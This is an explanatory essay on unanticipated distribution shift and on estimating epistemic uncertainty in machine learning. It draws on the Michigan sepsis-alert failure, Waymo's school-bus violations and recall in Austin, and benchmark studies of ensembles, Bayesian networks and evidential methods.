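The ability to distinguish sources could help large language models keep junk from spoiling their predictions about ordinary text. It had the opposite effect in the X-ray experiments, where the networks used the hospital as a substitute for evidence from the lungs. The effect depends on whether the source helps predict the label. Random letters carry no information about how an ordinary sentence will continue, but the hospital did predict who was ill, and training did not discourage the networks from using it.

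## Shifts that nobody anticipated

Engineers who plan to move their cars from San Francisco to Boston can film in Boston first. Rudner and Toner call this kind of shift relatively straightforward to manage, because the engineers know in advance what their data lack. They add that in most cases nobody can know beforehand which unexpected situations a system will encounter.

Snow in Boston is a known shift that the training data doesn't yet cover. A cow on a San Francisco freeway is rare, but it lies inside the support of the training distribution, so enough filming would eventually capture one. A type of vehicle that goes on sale next year is a change in the world, so no amount of filming this year can capture it.

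People often describe all of these as a shortage of data, but the shortages differ. Someone could collect the snow data but hasn't yet. Collecting enough data on the cow may take too long to be practical, and data on the new vehicle doesn't exist yet.

A shift is unanticipated when nobody thought of it, so nobody looked for data about it. Some changes in the world can be anticipated. If regulators announce in June that scooter riders will count as vehicles from January, engineers can relabel their images over the summer. They can also stage a rare event once somebody has thought of it.

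### Reducible afterwards

An error that is reducible after a shift may not have been preventable before it. Young's acquisition class, the set of available plans for collecting data, changes with time. Before the new vehicle exists, no plan includes a picture of it. A month after its launch, a plan to photograph it costs very little, so the uncertainty is reducible then, though it was not before the vehicle existed.

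For safety, the time between a shift and the arrival of a retrained model matters. Suppose a hospital's software screens 200 patients a day, and a shift raises the share of patients whose diagnosis it misses from 2% to 5%, or six more patients a day. If the staff notice after 20 days and a retrained model arrives 40 days later, 360 patients who would otherwise have been treated have gone undiagnosed. The new data, which may even consist of those patients' records, help the patients who come afterwards.

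Retraining may be enough for a system like Varshney's news site, which loses little by recommending the wrong story for two months. But when a system's errors injure people, retraining doesn't undo the harm already done.

### The chance of meeting something new

For rare events in a stable world, one can estimate how much is still missing without knowing what it is. The method is the Good-Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. Sort the cases seen so far into types and count the types that have occurred exactly once. The chance that the next case belongs to a new type is about

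(number of types seen once) / (number of cases)

If 10,000 recorded traffic situations include 400 that are each the only one of their type, the chance that the next situation is of a new type is about 400 / 10,000 = 4%.

The reason is that a case picked at random from the 10,000 has a 4% chance of being one of the 400, and so of being a type that does not occur among the other 9,999. If all the cases are independent draws from one distribution, the next case relates to the whole sample as the picked case relates to the rest, so 4% is a fair estimate of the chance that the next case will be a new type.

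The 4% is the combined probability of every type not yet seen, but we can't tell from it what those types are or how many there are. It also depends on how finely someone sorts the cases. There will be many more one-off types if "cyclist carrying a ladder in the rain" counts as its own type than if all cyclists count as one.

### Why the tail is slow to fill in

How quickly the 4% falls as data accumulate depends on how common the rare types are. Rank the types from the commonest to the rarest, and suppose that their probabilities follow a power law with exponent a, which must be greater than 1:

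pₖ = C / kᵃ

Here k is the rank and C is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. In n cases, type k should occur about n · pₖ times. Most types that should have occurred more than once have appeared by then, and most of those that should have occurred less than once have not. The boundary is the rank K at which n · p_K = 1, which gives

K = (Cn)^(1/a)

The chance that the next case is new is roughly the total probability of all the types beyond K. Replacing the sum by an integral gives

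C / (a − 1) · K^−(a − 1)

Since K grows as n^(1/a), this chance falls as n^−(1 − 1/a). The sharp boundary is a simplification, but a more careful calculation changes only the constant factor.

At a = 2, the chance falls as n^−0.5, so a hundredfold increase in data cuts it by a factor of 10. At a = 1.25, it falls as n^−0.2, and the same increase cuts it by a factor of only 2.5.

| Cases collected | Chance of a new type, a = 2 | Chance of a new type, a = 1.25 |
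|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4% | 4% |
| 1 million | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| 100 million | 0.04% | 0.63% |

Reaching 0.04% at a = 1.25 would take about 10¹⁴ cases. As cases accumulate, the number of new types keeps growing in proportion to n^(1/a). At this value of a, a fleet that drives a hundred times as far encounters about forty times as many types.

A distribution of events has a heavy tail if its many rare types of event have a large combined probability. In *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018), Philip Koopman argued that if surprises on the road are distributed this way, developers of self-driving cars may never reach acceptable safety by driving until something fails, fixing it and driving on.

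Suppose a car meets a dangerous surprise once every million miles. If there are ten types of surprise, each occurring once every 10 million miles, then 100 million miles of driving will show each type about ten times, and fixing them all removes the danger. If there are instead 100,000 types, each occurring once every 100 billion miles, the same driving will reveal about 100 surprises, nearly all of different types. Fixing them all removes 0.1% of the danger, and the next 100 million miles will reveal about 100 more.

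These distances are realistic. *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), a notice from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, reports that Waymo's self-driving cars passed 100 million miles in July 2025 and were adding about two million a week. At that pace, the fleet would encounter an event that occurs once in a billion miles about once every ten years.

Ordinary conditions can combine to produce a rare event. Varshney and Alemzadeh describe a fatal collision between a truck and a car in autopilot mode, the first known death in over 130 million miles of such driving. They attribute it to a combination of the truck's height, its white colour against a bright sky and the position of the vehicles across the road, each of which is ordinary. The number of possible combinations grows quickly with the number of conditions, which is one reason to expect a heavy tail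 of rare events.

One reply to Koopman is that an unfamiliar situation is not always dangerous. A car that has never met a sofa on the freeway can still brake for a large object. If 4% of situations are new and the car mishandles one in fifty of those, novelty causes failures in 0.08% of all situations. The arithmetic of the tail applies only to the types of situation that the car cannot handle by generalising from others, and there may be far fewer of these. Koopman accepts part of this, since he recommends generalising from observed events to whole classes of unusual situations.

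Engineers can also simulate some rare events instead of waiting for them. Varshney and Alemzadeh suggest testing surgical robots in virtual environments that simulate control failures, noisy sensors and wrong commands from novice operators. A simulator can produce in an afternoon an event that a fleet would meet once in a decade. But it can produce only events that somebody thought of or that a random search over hand-chosen features happens to find.

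A defender of the cars can also argue that human drivers face surprises too, so the cars should be judged by whether they handle them better. Koopman's *The Waymo School Bus Problem* quotes Waymo's statement that its cars have twelve times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human benchmarks. If that is right, rare situations have not kept the cars from doing well on average. But the fleet could still do well on average if every car made the same mistake in one particular situation.

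None of these replies refutes the mathematics, but that does not mean driving has a heavy tail of dangerous events. That depends on the exponent, which is hard to measure because nobody has recorded most of the events in the tail.

### A sepsis alert in April 2020

The Good-Turing estimate assumes that the next case comes from the same distribution as the earlier ones, so it gives no information about what comes next once the world changes. Finlayson and colleagues describe an instance in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (2021). The University of Michigan Hospital used a model from the software company Epic Systems that raised an alert when a patient seemed likely to have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In April 2020 the hospital switched the model off because it was raising false alerts. The Covid-19 pandemic had changed the hospital's mix of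 patients and the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis.

As an invented example, suppose that 20 of every 100 feverish patients in 2019 had bacterial sepsis. A model trained on these patients would give a feverish patient a 20% chance of having it. In April 2020, 300 feverish patients with Covid-19 arrive in addition to the usual 100. Assume for simplicity that none of the 300 has bacterial sepsis. The correct chance is now 20 in 400, or 5%. If the alert goes off at 15%, it goes off for all 400 patients, and false alarms rise from 80 to 380.

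More records from 2019 would only have made the 20% figure more precise. A column for Covid-19 test results might have restored a stable relation between the inputs and the diagnosis, but nobody could have added that column in 2019. By the summer of 2020 the missing data was plentiful, so in hindsight the error looks like a clear case of reducible uncertainty.

A Good-Turing estimate from the 2019 records would not have helped anyone anticipate the shift. It might have put the chance of a new type of patient at 4%, which could have been accurate until the end of 2019. But the share of patients with a new disease in April 2020 depended on the course of an epidemic, and the old records contained no evidence about that. If the hospital had sorted patients by symptoms, many Covid-19 cases would not have counted as new, because fever with a cough was a familiar type.

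The hospital responded at first by no longer using the model. This protected patients and staff from bad alerts, but it also deprived them of any good ones the model would have given.

### Waymo and the school buses

In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and stay stopped. In autumn 2025, Waymo's driverless cars repeatedly passed stopped buses in Austin. According to official records, the problem was more complicated than an apparent gap in the training data, though the school district later helped Waymo collect more.

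Waymo explained the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with NHTSA. Waymo's software has features that keep its cars from blocking priority vehicles, such as school buses. A software release of 20 August 2025, which Waymo deployed broadly in mid-September, changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. After the change, a car that had stopped for a school bus would sometimes calculate that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on to clear the way.

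On this account, Waymo caused the shift by changing its own system. The streets had not changed, and the buses were neither new nor rare. The features that avoid blocking other vehicles were old, but the predictions feeding into them were new, so a change in one part of the software created a distribution shift for another. The resulting behaviour seems to have surprised Waymo's engineers. They could still have prevented it, because school buses were available for testing before the release, whereas the sepsis alert's failure was not preventable in this way.

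The first event that Waymo attributes to this fault happened on 22 September. Its engineers identified the behaviour in October, and the company installed a correction in all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. The fleet drove some 16 million miles in the eight weeks between the first known event and the end of the repair. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, but no collisions resulted.

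The Austin Independent School District's letter to Waymo of 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), counts 19 violations since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week. Five came after Waymo had written on 5 November that software updates were in place. In one of these, a car passed a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Waymo was still installing the updates until 17 November, so the five violations do not prove that the updates failed. The district demanded that the cars stay off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3:00 to 7:00 p.m.

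Waymo declined. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers in this situation. Human drivers do set a low standard. School Bus Fleet, a trade magazine, notes that Austin's buses recorded thousands of violations that school year, the vast majority by people. But there are also far more human drivers than Waymo cars, so settling the claim would require comparing violations per encounter with a stopped bus.

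The data collection took place in mid-December. *A School District Tried to Help Train Waymos to Stop*, Briefly's digest of a WIRED report, describes a half-day event in a school parking lot, for which district employees gathered buses and stop-arm signals from across the fleet. Waymo recorded the vehicles and their flashing lights.

More violations followed. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board, describes one from 12 January 2026. On a clear, dry morning, a Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up students. The car sent a question to the company's remote assistance staff: "is this a school bus with active signals?" An employee in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus,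 and nobody was hit.

More pictures of buses would not have corrected the employee's answer, but if the car sent the question because its own recognition was uncertain, they might have made the question unnecessary. In that case, the December recordings addressed a real weakness, though a different one from the fault in the recall report. The recordings came only about four weeks before the incident, so they may not yet have influenced the software in the car.

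*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) gives the district's count as 24 by mid-January. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported 25 tickets by 9 March. If the two figures are comparable, violations fell from about 1.5 a week before 20 November to about one every two and a half weeks afterwards. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* describes a further case on 25 March, again with children boarding.

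The decline suggests that something Waymo did worked, but it began around the November correction, before anyone had collected data in the parking lot. Because there were so few events and school holidays fell in the middle of the period, the figures are not enough to separate the effect of the recordings from that of the software change.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, and the agency said that most of the incidents came after Waymo had reported the correction complete. Austin's own count shows the opposite, with 19 of the first 25 incidents by 20 November, so the agency is presumably counting a different set. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA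 ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (2026).

### Unknown unknowns as "ontological" uncertainty

*Safety Assurance with Ensemble-based Uncertainty Estimation and overlapping alternative Predictions* (Eilers, Burton and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three levels of uncertainty, the last of which covers unanticipated situations. Statistical uncertainty can be expressed in numbers such as confidence intervals. Scenario uncertainty can be expressed only as a list of plausible situations, without probabilities. Ontological uncertainty is a lack of awareness that one's knowledge of the system is incomplete. The paper takes this last term from Gansch and Adee (2020) and adds that resolving ontological uncertainty requires an external perspective.

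The argument for putting unanticipated shifts in a separate category is that the usual tools only work for shifts someone has thought of. If none of the candidate models allows for a new virus, they may all agree about a feverish patient, so the mutual-information measure is close to zero even though every model is wrong. A plan for collecting data has the same limitation, because someone has to decide which data to collect.

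One objection to treating ontological uncertainty as a separate category is that failing to anticipate a shift is a form of ignorance, and so already counts as epistemic uncertainty. Eilers and colleagues do not fully separate the two either. They treat ontological uncertainty as a cause of gaps in a system's specification, which then produce epistemic uncertainty in the trained model.

People can also know that their list of possible situations is incomplete without knowing what is missing. For example, an engineer can use the Good-Turing estimate to predict that 4% of situations will be new, as long as the world stays the same. By Eilers and colleagues' definition, only someone who believes the list is complete has ontological uncertainty. The term is therefore useful for describing a mistake people make, but not for naming a quantity that a model could report.

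In one experiment, an ensemble of agents learned to cross a ten-by-ten grid with ten obstacles, then faced an added obstacle of a kind they had never met. An outside program, the "observer", treated disagreement over which move to make as a sign of danger. Agents also disagree when two routes are equally good, so an improved version subtracted the disagreement that remained after replacing the strange obstacle with a familiar one.

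Without an observer, the average probability of hitting the new obstacle was 4.2%. The simple observer reduced it to 0.39% and the improved one to 0.25%, and both raised false alarms about 11% of the time. These figures assume that an agent always avoids the obstacle after an alarm. More importantly, the improved observer works only if somebody has already identified the strange object so that it can be replaced. The researchers knew about the obstacle even though the agents did not, so the test did not involve the kind of unawareness they define.

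### Protection without the missing data

Varshney and Alemzadeh apply four strategies from older branches of engineering to machine learning: inherently safe design, safety reserves, safe fail and procedural safeguards. All four can offer some protection against a shift before anyone has data about it.

**Inherently safe design** removes a hazard instead of controlling it, such as by filling an airship with a gas that cannot burn. In machine learning, Varshney and Alemzadeh recommend using models that people can read and leaving out inputs that have no causal connection with the outcome. They used readable rules to predict which IBM employees would resign. The rules showed that some predictions relied on contracts that bound staff to stay for a fixed period after IBM bought their company. That pattern was real in the old data but would not continue, so relying on it would have improved accuracy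 only on similar data. This strategy may lower accuracy as long as nothing changes.

Developers can also remove a hazard by restricting where a system operates. NHTSA's records describe two examples from 2026, both involving Waymo. The company's cars could slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads, so Waymo tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps while it worked on a permanent remedy. Waymo also restricted freeway driving because its cars could enter closed construction zones on freeways. The Austin school district had demanded a similar restriction, that the cars stay off the road during bus hours.

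A restriction takes effect quickly and needs no new training data. In these cases, though, it came after the company had found the problem. A restriction chosen in advance has to be broad to cover hazards that nobody has listed. Keeping a car below 25 miles per hour makes many unforeseen collisions less severe but also makes the car less useful.

**Safety reserves** correspond to building a bridge stronger than its expected load requires. Let θ stand for whatever is uncertain about the deployment distribution, R(h, θ) for the risk of classifier h under θ, and R\*(θ) for the lowest risk achievable by someone who knew θ. One then chooses the h that minimises the worst shortfall:

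max over θ of [R(h, θ) − R\*(θ)]

Suppose we must choose between two classifiers. A misclassifies 2% of dry images and 10% of wet ones, while B misclassifies 4% of both. The share of wet images in use may be anything from 5% to 60%. At 5%, A's error rate is 2.4%, which is 1.6 points better than B's. At 60%, it is 6.8%, which is 2.8 points worse. Ordinary training on San Francisco images, of which 5% are wet, would choose A. The worst-case rule chooses B, because B's largest shortfall is smaller. If the share of wet images then stays at 5%, the car makes 1.6 more errors per hundred images than it would have made with A.

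This protects against any amount of rain in the stated range, including amounts that nobody predicted. It does not protect against snow, because θ describes only wet and dry roads. Some methods consider every distribution within a certain distance of the training distribution instead of a list of conditions, but someone must still choose the distance and how to measure it.

**Safe fail** means that a system does no harm when it fails, like an electrical fuse. For a classifier, this usually means a reject option, where the system gives no answer and passes the case to a person. Many systems reject inputs that lie close to the boundary between classes. Varshney and Alemzadeh point out that this is sensible only where training examples are plentiful. Elsewhere, the boundary's position reflects the model's built-in assumptions, so an input far from it can get an unjustifiably confident answer.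 They recommend always sending inputs with rare combinations of features to a person. In the IBM project, one such case was an employee in Australia who had gone 17 years without a promotion.

Rudner and Toner explain that developers who want to train a model to answer "none of the above" rarely have data representing everything that answer should cover. Adding a "void" class, as Williams suggested, teaches a model to recognise the strange objects in the training set and others like them. Whether detectors catch the rest has to be tested separately.

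Rejection also has drawbacks. If 4% of cases are of a new type, even a perfect detector sends one case in 25 to a person. The person needs time to decide, and there is usually enough when a doctor is reading a scan but not when a car is travelling at 60 miles per hour. For decisions within milliseconds, Varshney and Alemzadeh think only something like a dead man's switch, which stops the machine in a reasonable manner, is feasible. The person can also be wrong. The Waymo car of 12 January stopped and referred the decision to a human, as a safe-fail design should, but the human answered wrongly and the car drove past the bus.

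A system can detect a hazard and still respond wrongly. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo writes that on faster roads its cars might slow down but keep driving after detecting a flooded lane that could be impassable.

**Procedural safeguards** are measures outside the system, such as audits, staff training, monitoring and open data that outsiders can inspect. Monitoring cannot prevent the first error after an unanticipated shift, but it can shorten the time before someone acts. If a classifier's error rate rises from 2.4% to 5.2%, as it did in the rainier city, checking 500 images should turn up about 26 errors instead of 12. Chance alone would rarely produce such a difference, so a team that checks 100 images a day would probably notice within a week. If the correct labels take three months to arrive, as they may for a diagnosis, the warning will be delayed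 by three months too.

Sampling of this kind cannot find very rare failures. Austin recorded about 1.5 violations a week while Waymo's whole fleet was driving two million miles a week, and no random check of a few hundred moments would have found one. Waymo found the event of 22 September through its own field monitoring. Much of the later evidence came from cameras that the school district already had on its buses. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* reports that the cameras send footage of suspected violations to a contractor, whose staff filter it before the district's police decide whether to issue a citation. The district had the kind of external perspective that Eilers and colleagues call for, and it could detect violations whether or not the cars were uncertain.

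## What estimates of epistemic uncertainty measure

Passing doubtful cases to a person requires a number for how doubtful each case is. Epistemic uncertainty, measured as the mutual information between the label and the true model, has a definite value once the prior and the data are specified. Nobody can calculate that value for a real network, so engineers use an estimator, a procedure whose output should approximate it. *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the true value is unavailable for comparison. Researchers therefore usually judge an estimator by how much it helps with another task, such as OOD detection.

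### Four kinds of estimator

The networks in an ensemble differ only in their random starting weights. Suppose five of them assign an image probabilities of 0.60, 0.65, 0.70, 0.75 and 0.90 for "pedestrian", with "cyclist" the only alternative. The averaged prediction is 0.72, which has an entropy of 0.855 bits. The five predictions have an average entropy of 0.813 bits. The estimate of epistemic uncertainty is the difference, 0.042 bits. Training pushes the networks toward the same predictions on the training images but does not directly control their predictions on other images. The method assumes that the random starting weights leave the networks different enough for their predictions to differ on those other images.

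A Bayesian neural network starts from a prior over the weights, usually a bell curve centred on zero for each weight, and draws sample settings from the posterior. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the most faithful method in common use, visits each region of weight space about in proportion to its posterior probability, but it is very slow. The Laplace approximation needs less compute. It finds one good setting of the weights and fits a bell curve around it, narrow in the directions where a small change would greatly increase the loss. Each sampled setting gives a prediction, and the same entropy formula applies. Far from the data, the spread of these predictions depends heavily on the prior, because the data barely constrain the weights that matter there.

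An evidential network estimates epistemic uncertainty in a single pass. It outputs one positive number per class rather than one probability, and together these numbers define a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over possible probabilities. With two classes, outputs of 1 and 1 make every probability of "pedestrian" from 0 to 1 equally plausible, and the mutual information is 0.28 bits. Outputs of 10 and 10 concentrate the distribution around one half, and the mutual information falls to 0.035 bits. The method assumes that the network will give small outputs on unfamiliar inputs, although the training data contain none. Young cites a proof by Bengs and colleagues (2022) that minimising a loss does not by itself lead to faithful estimates of this kind.

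A credal set is a set of candidate probability distributions, with no need to say how probable each one is. Wang and colleagues build one from an ensemble's predictions by taking the lowest and highest probability for each class and including every distribution within those limits. The five networks above give "pedestrian" a range of 0.60 to 0.90. One measure of epistemic uncertainty is the width of this range, 0.30. Another is the highest entropy in the set minus the lowest, 0.971 − 0.469 = 0.502 bits. If all five networks make the same mistake on a snowy image, the range is narrow and wrong.

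An uncertainty estimate can depend as much on the estimator as on the input. In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers to tell tall rectangles from wide ones and then tested them on irregular polygons. An ensemble's aleatoric and epistemic estimates both rose. With a Laplace approximation, almost all of the increase was epistemic, and the total uncertainty was about five times the ensemble's.

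### Conflict and ignorance

Even with an exact posterior, mutual information can be higher for a learner that seems to know more. Suppose one learner considers every probability of "pedestrian" from 0 to 1 equally plausible, which gives the 0.28 bits above. A second learner is sure that objects of this kind all have the same label, but considers the two labels equally likely. Its mutual information is 1 bit, the maximum for two classes.

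Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict between the candidate models more than ignorance. They accept that the numbers are mathematically correct. If the first learner found out the true probability, 0.72 bits of uncertainty about the label would remain on average, while the second learner would have none left. So 0.28 bits correctly measures how much of the first learner's uncertainty about the label better knowledge could remove, and is misleading only as a measure of how little that learner knows.

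### Disagreement that disappears with training

The other problems arise when estimates differ from the true mutual information. Young tested ensembles on the two-region example with 10% label noise at X = 1. The true mutual information there stays at 0.368 nats no matter how many examples from X = 0 the learner has seen.

Young's experiment used ensembles of eight small networks, trained to minimise expected loss over the whole problem. The hidden bit J is as likely to be 0 as 1, so the prediction with the lowest expected loss is 50–50. Early in training, the networks disagreed by 0.231 nats. After 3,000 times as much training, they had all learned to predict 50–50 and their disagreement had fallen to 0.00035 nats, although the true value was still 0.368 nats.

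The averaged prediction was correct, so a system that acts on total uncertainty would still treat the input as doubtful. But the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is wrong, because nearly all of the uncertainty is counted as aleatoric when more than half is epistemic. An engineer relying on the split would conclude that more labels could not help, even though a few labels from X = 1 would remove most of the epistemic part.

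Young proves that this will happen to a wide range of disagreement measures whenever training leads every network to the same best predictor. The theorem applies to models trained on many simulated datasets to predict from whatever data they receive. An ordinary ensemble learns from a single dataset, and its networks disagree for a different reason, which is that many settings of the weights may fit that dataset equally well.

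### Disagreement set by the starting weights

Suppose a linear model predicts stopping distance in metres as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ describes the car's speed and x₂ the depth of snow. Every training example comes from a dry road, so x₂ is always 0. Training adjusts w₁, but w₂ has no effect on any training prediction and keeps its random starting value. On a road with x₂ = 1, the predictions of the models in an ensemble therefore differ by exactly the differences in their starting values of w₂. The predictions have a standard deviation of 0.1 metres if engineers drew those values with a standard deviation of 0.1, and 10 metres if they used 10, so the spread contains no information about how snow affects stopping distance.

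Young derives the general formula for linear models that have more weights than training examples and fit them exactly. At an input x, the variance of the ensemble's predictions is

α² · ‖Px‖²

Here α is the standard deviation of the starting weights, and Px is the part of x that lies in directions absent from the training examples. If the true weights come from a Gaussian prior with standard deviation τ, the correct Bayesian variance is τ² · ‖Px‖². The ensemble's estimate is wrong by a factor of (α/τ)², which can be arbitrarily large or small. In Young's experiments with 60 weights and 20 examples, the variance of ensembles of 256 models matched α² · ‖Px‖² with a median error of 1.9%.

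The factor (α/τ)² in the formula is the same for every input, so the ensemble ranks inputs by uncertainty exactly as the correct posterior would. This is enough for a detector that needs only a ranking, but an engineer deciding whether the uncertainty is large enough to justify a winter of filming in Boston also needs its correct size. The result covers only linear models. Young places practical ensembles, which use early stopping and tuned starting weights, somewhere between this case and the collapse.

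### The log M limit

The disagreement in an ensemble of M models, measured as mutual information, is at most log M because it cannot exceed the uncertainty about which model is right. For five models, the limit is 1.61 nats (2.32 bits), reached only if each model assigns all its probability to a different class. A sixth model would raise the limit only to 1.79 nats.

The limit matters most when there are many more classes than models. With two classes, mutual information cannot exceed 0.69 nats, however many models there are. Total uncertainty can reach 6.91 nats for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, but with five models the epistemic part, as measured by mutual information, can be at most 1.61 nats.

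The limit alone does not explain why epistemic uncertainty failed to distinguish the house numbers that Aldomà and colleagues mixed with CIFAR-10 photographs. In their experiment, epistemic uncertainty rose steadily with the aleatoric estimate, along a roughly logarithmic curve. Among images with the same aleatoric estimate, average epistemic uncertainty was lower in test sets with a larger share of house numbers, the opposite of what one would expect. The networks were simple, with about 68% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so they probably disagreed about many ordinary photographs too. Stronger networks might separate the two groups better.

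### Two estimates that rise and fall together

The same pattern occurs in much stronger networks. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) tested twelve methods that split uncertainty into epistemic and aleatoric parts, including ensembles, dropout, Laplace approximations and evidential networks. It measured the rank correlation between the two estimates, which is 1 if both put the images in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. On ImageNet the correlation was at least 0.78 for every method, and on CIFAR-10 it was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve. Estimates this similar could hardly help an engineer decide whether to collect more images or buy a better camera.

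Some of the correlation could be real. Ambiguous images are rarer than clear ones in ImageNet's training data, so we would expect a model to have higher epistemic uncertainty about them. Mucsányi and colleagues estimated this part by comparing the models' epistemic estimates with disagreement among human annotators, and found correlations of at most 0.45. They also found a correlation of only 0.15 between an ordinary network's uncertainty and the distance of an image's internal features from those of the training images.

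de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, object that correlation is the wrong test. If the two true uncertainties are correlated in a dataset, accurate estimates of them must be correlated as well. They instead tried to change one uncertainty at a time. Training on between 1% and 100% of the data should change only the epistemic estimate, and randomly replacing the labels of a growing share of the training examples should change only the aleatoric one.

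On CIFAR-10, the epistemic estimate from the entropy formula fell as the training set grew, as it should. The aleatoric estimate rose, though it should have stayed level. In a similar earlier experiment, Wimmer and colleagues found that the aleatoric estimate fell in three of four cases. The difference may be due to training time, since de Jong and colleagues trained longer on the smaller sets so that the networks would fit them properly. Either way, the aleatoric estimate depends on how much the model has learned, unlike true aleatoric uncertainty.

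An ensemble trained from scratch on ImageNet did better. Its epistemic estimate closely followed the size of the training set and had a correlation of only 0.015 with the effect of label noise. The aleatoric estimate still failed, because its correlation with the effect of training-set size was 0.947. Since people use the epistemic estimate to decide about data, this result is the best evidence in its favour.

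The result did not hold for networks that started from pretrained weights. When de Jong and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of one ImageNet-trained network on CIFAR-10, the epistemic estimates were very small, and each estimate responded strongly to the uncertainty it should have ignored, with correlations above 0.9. Copies that start from the same weights tend to differ less. Fine-tuning a pretrained network is a common way to build a classifier. Mucsányi and colleagues also used pretrained networks on ImageNet, which may explain part of the conflict between the two papers.

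Even the good result is limited in scope, because De Jong and colleagues varied the amount of data from a single distribution. They tested whether the estimate responds to sample-reducible uncertainty, but not whether it would be high for inputs that no amount of that data covers.

### The prior outside the support

In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues compared several methods' uncertainty estimates under distribution shift. Aldomà and colleagues summarise the results as poor for every method, with an ensemble of five networks doing best. The Bayesian methods of the time may have done poorly because they approximated the posterior only roughly, in which case a closer approximation might have done better.

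Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues reported the opposite in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (2021). They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which took several hours on eight processors even for small networks. A Bayesian network was over five percentage points more accurate than a single network with standard training on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, but on heavily pixelated versions its accuracy was 44%, compared with 69% for the single network.

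Their explanation resembles the stopping-distance model. In MNIST's images of handwritten digits, the corner pixels are always black, which is stored as zero. A weight attached to such a pixel has no effect on any training prediction, so its posterior is the same as its prior, and it takes a random value in each sampled network. If fog brightens the corners of a test image, these random weights add noise to the prediction. Standard training penalises large weights, which pushes the unused ones toward zero, so the corners barely affect the single network's prediction. Izmailov and colleagues show that the same problem arises whenever a combination of input features is constant in the training data.

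A new prior that keeps weights small in directions the training data do not use improved accuracy under shift. It works because people know that the corners of a digit image are irrelevant. In the stopping-distance model, the same prior would keep w₂ close to zero and confidently predict that snow makes no difference. Both priors fit the dry-road data equally well, so choosing between them requires knowledge of snow.

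Bayes' rule does not guarantee high epistemic uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs. D'Angelo and Henning (2021) show this in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* with an example of two candidate models, g and h, that give different answers for every input. If the data rule out h, epistemic uncertainty vanishes everywhere, including at inputs far from any training example. Uncertainty stays high on unfamiliar inputs only if the prior includes models that agree on the data and differ on those inputs.

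Some priors do behave this way. A Gaussian process is a Bayesian model with a prior over functions instead of weights, and a formula called the kernel determines how closely the function's values at two inputs are related. With the popular RBF kernel, this depends only on the distance between the inputs. After one noise-free observation, and with a prior variance of 1, the remaining variance at distance r is

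1 − exp(−r²/l²)

where l is a chosen length scale. It is 0.01 at a distance of 0.1l, 0.63 at l and almost exactly 1 at 3l, so uncertainty is high wherever there are no data nearby.

Very wide neural networks behave like Gaussian processes, so D'Angelo and Henning could calculate the networks' uncertainty exactly. For networks with ReLU units, a common design, the kernel doesn't act as a measure of distance between inputs, and uncertainty did not follow the density of the data. In an experiment with handwritten digits, the points of lowest uncertainty were not always familiar images. Smaller networks sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo showed similar patterns on simple problems, so poor approximation cannot fully explain the results.

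A prior that gives high uncertainty far from the data can also make predictions worse. On data from a repeating pattern, the RBF kernel, which gives such a prior, had a squared test error of 0.029, compared with 0.014 for a prior restricted to repeating functions. The restricted prior also gave confident predictions far outside the data. That confidence is justified if the pattern continues, just as an engineer can be confident that an electronic component will fail at 500 °C.

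### Posterior sampling and better measures

Defenders of these methods can say that the failures come from shortcuts in approximating the posterior. Young agrees that an ensemble drawn from the true posterior would work in the two-region example. About half of its members would predict a 90% chance of a 1 at X = 1 and the rest a 10% chance, and with enough members their disagreement would be about 0.368 nats. For the linear models, Osband and colleagues (2018) show how to turn an ensemble into posterior samples by drawing the starting weights from the prior, so that α equals τ, and keeping training tied to those weights.

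This answers the objection that disagreement can never measure epistemic uncertainty, but the answer depends on having a suitable prior. In the stopping-distance model, any value of α is correct for some prior, and data from dry roads cannot be used to tell which prior is reasonable. Someone who knows how snow affects braking could choose a reasonable one. It is much harder to state a prior over millions of weights that captures how snow changes a cyclist's appearance.

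A more practical defence is that estimators are improving on benchmarks. In the ImageNet tests in *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026), ensembles and a recent credal method clearly outperformed a single network at detecting very unfamiliar images, though evidential networks were among the worst. The single network was highly competitive at setting aside likely mistakes on ordinary images.

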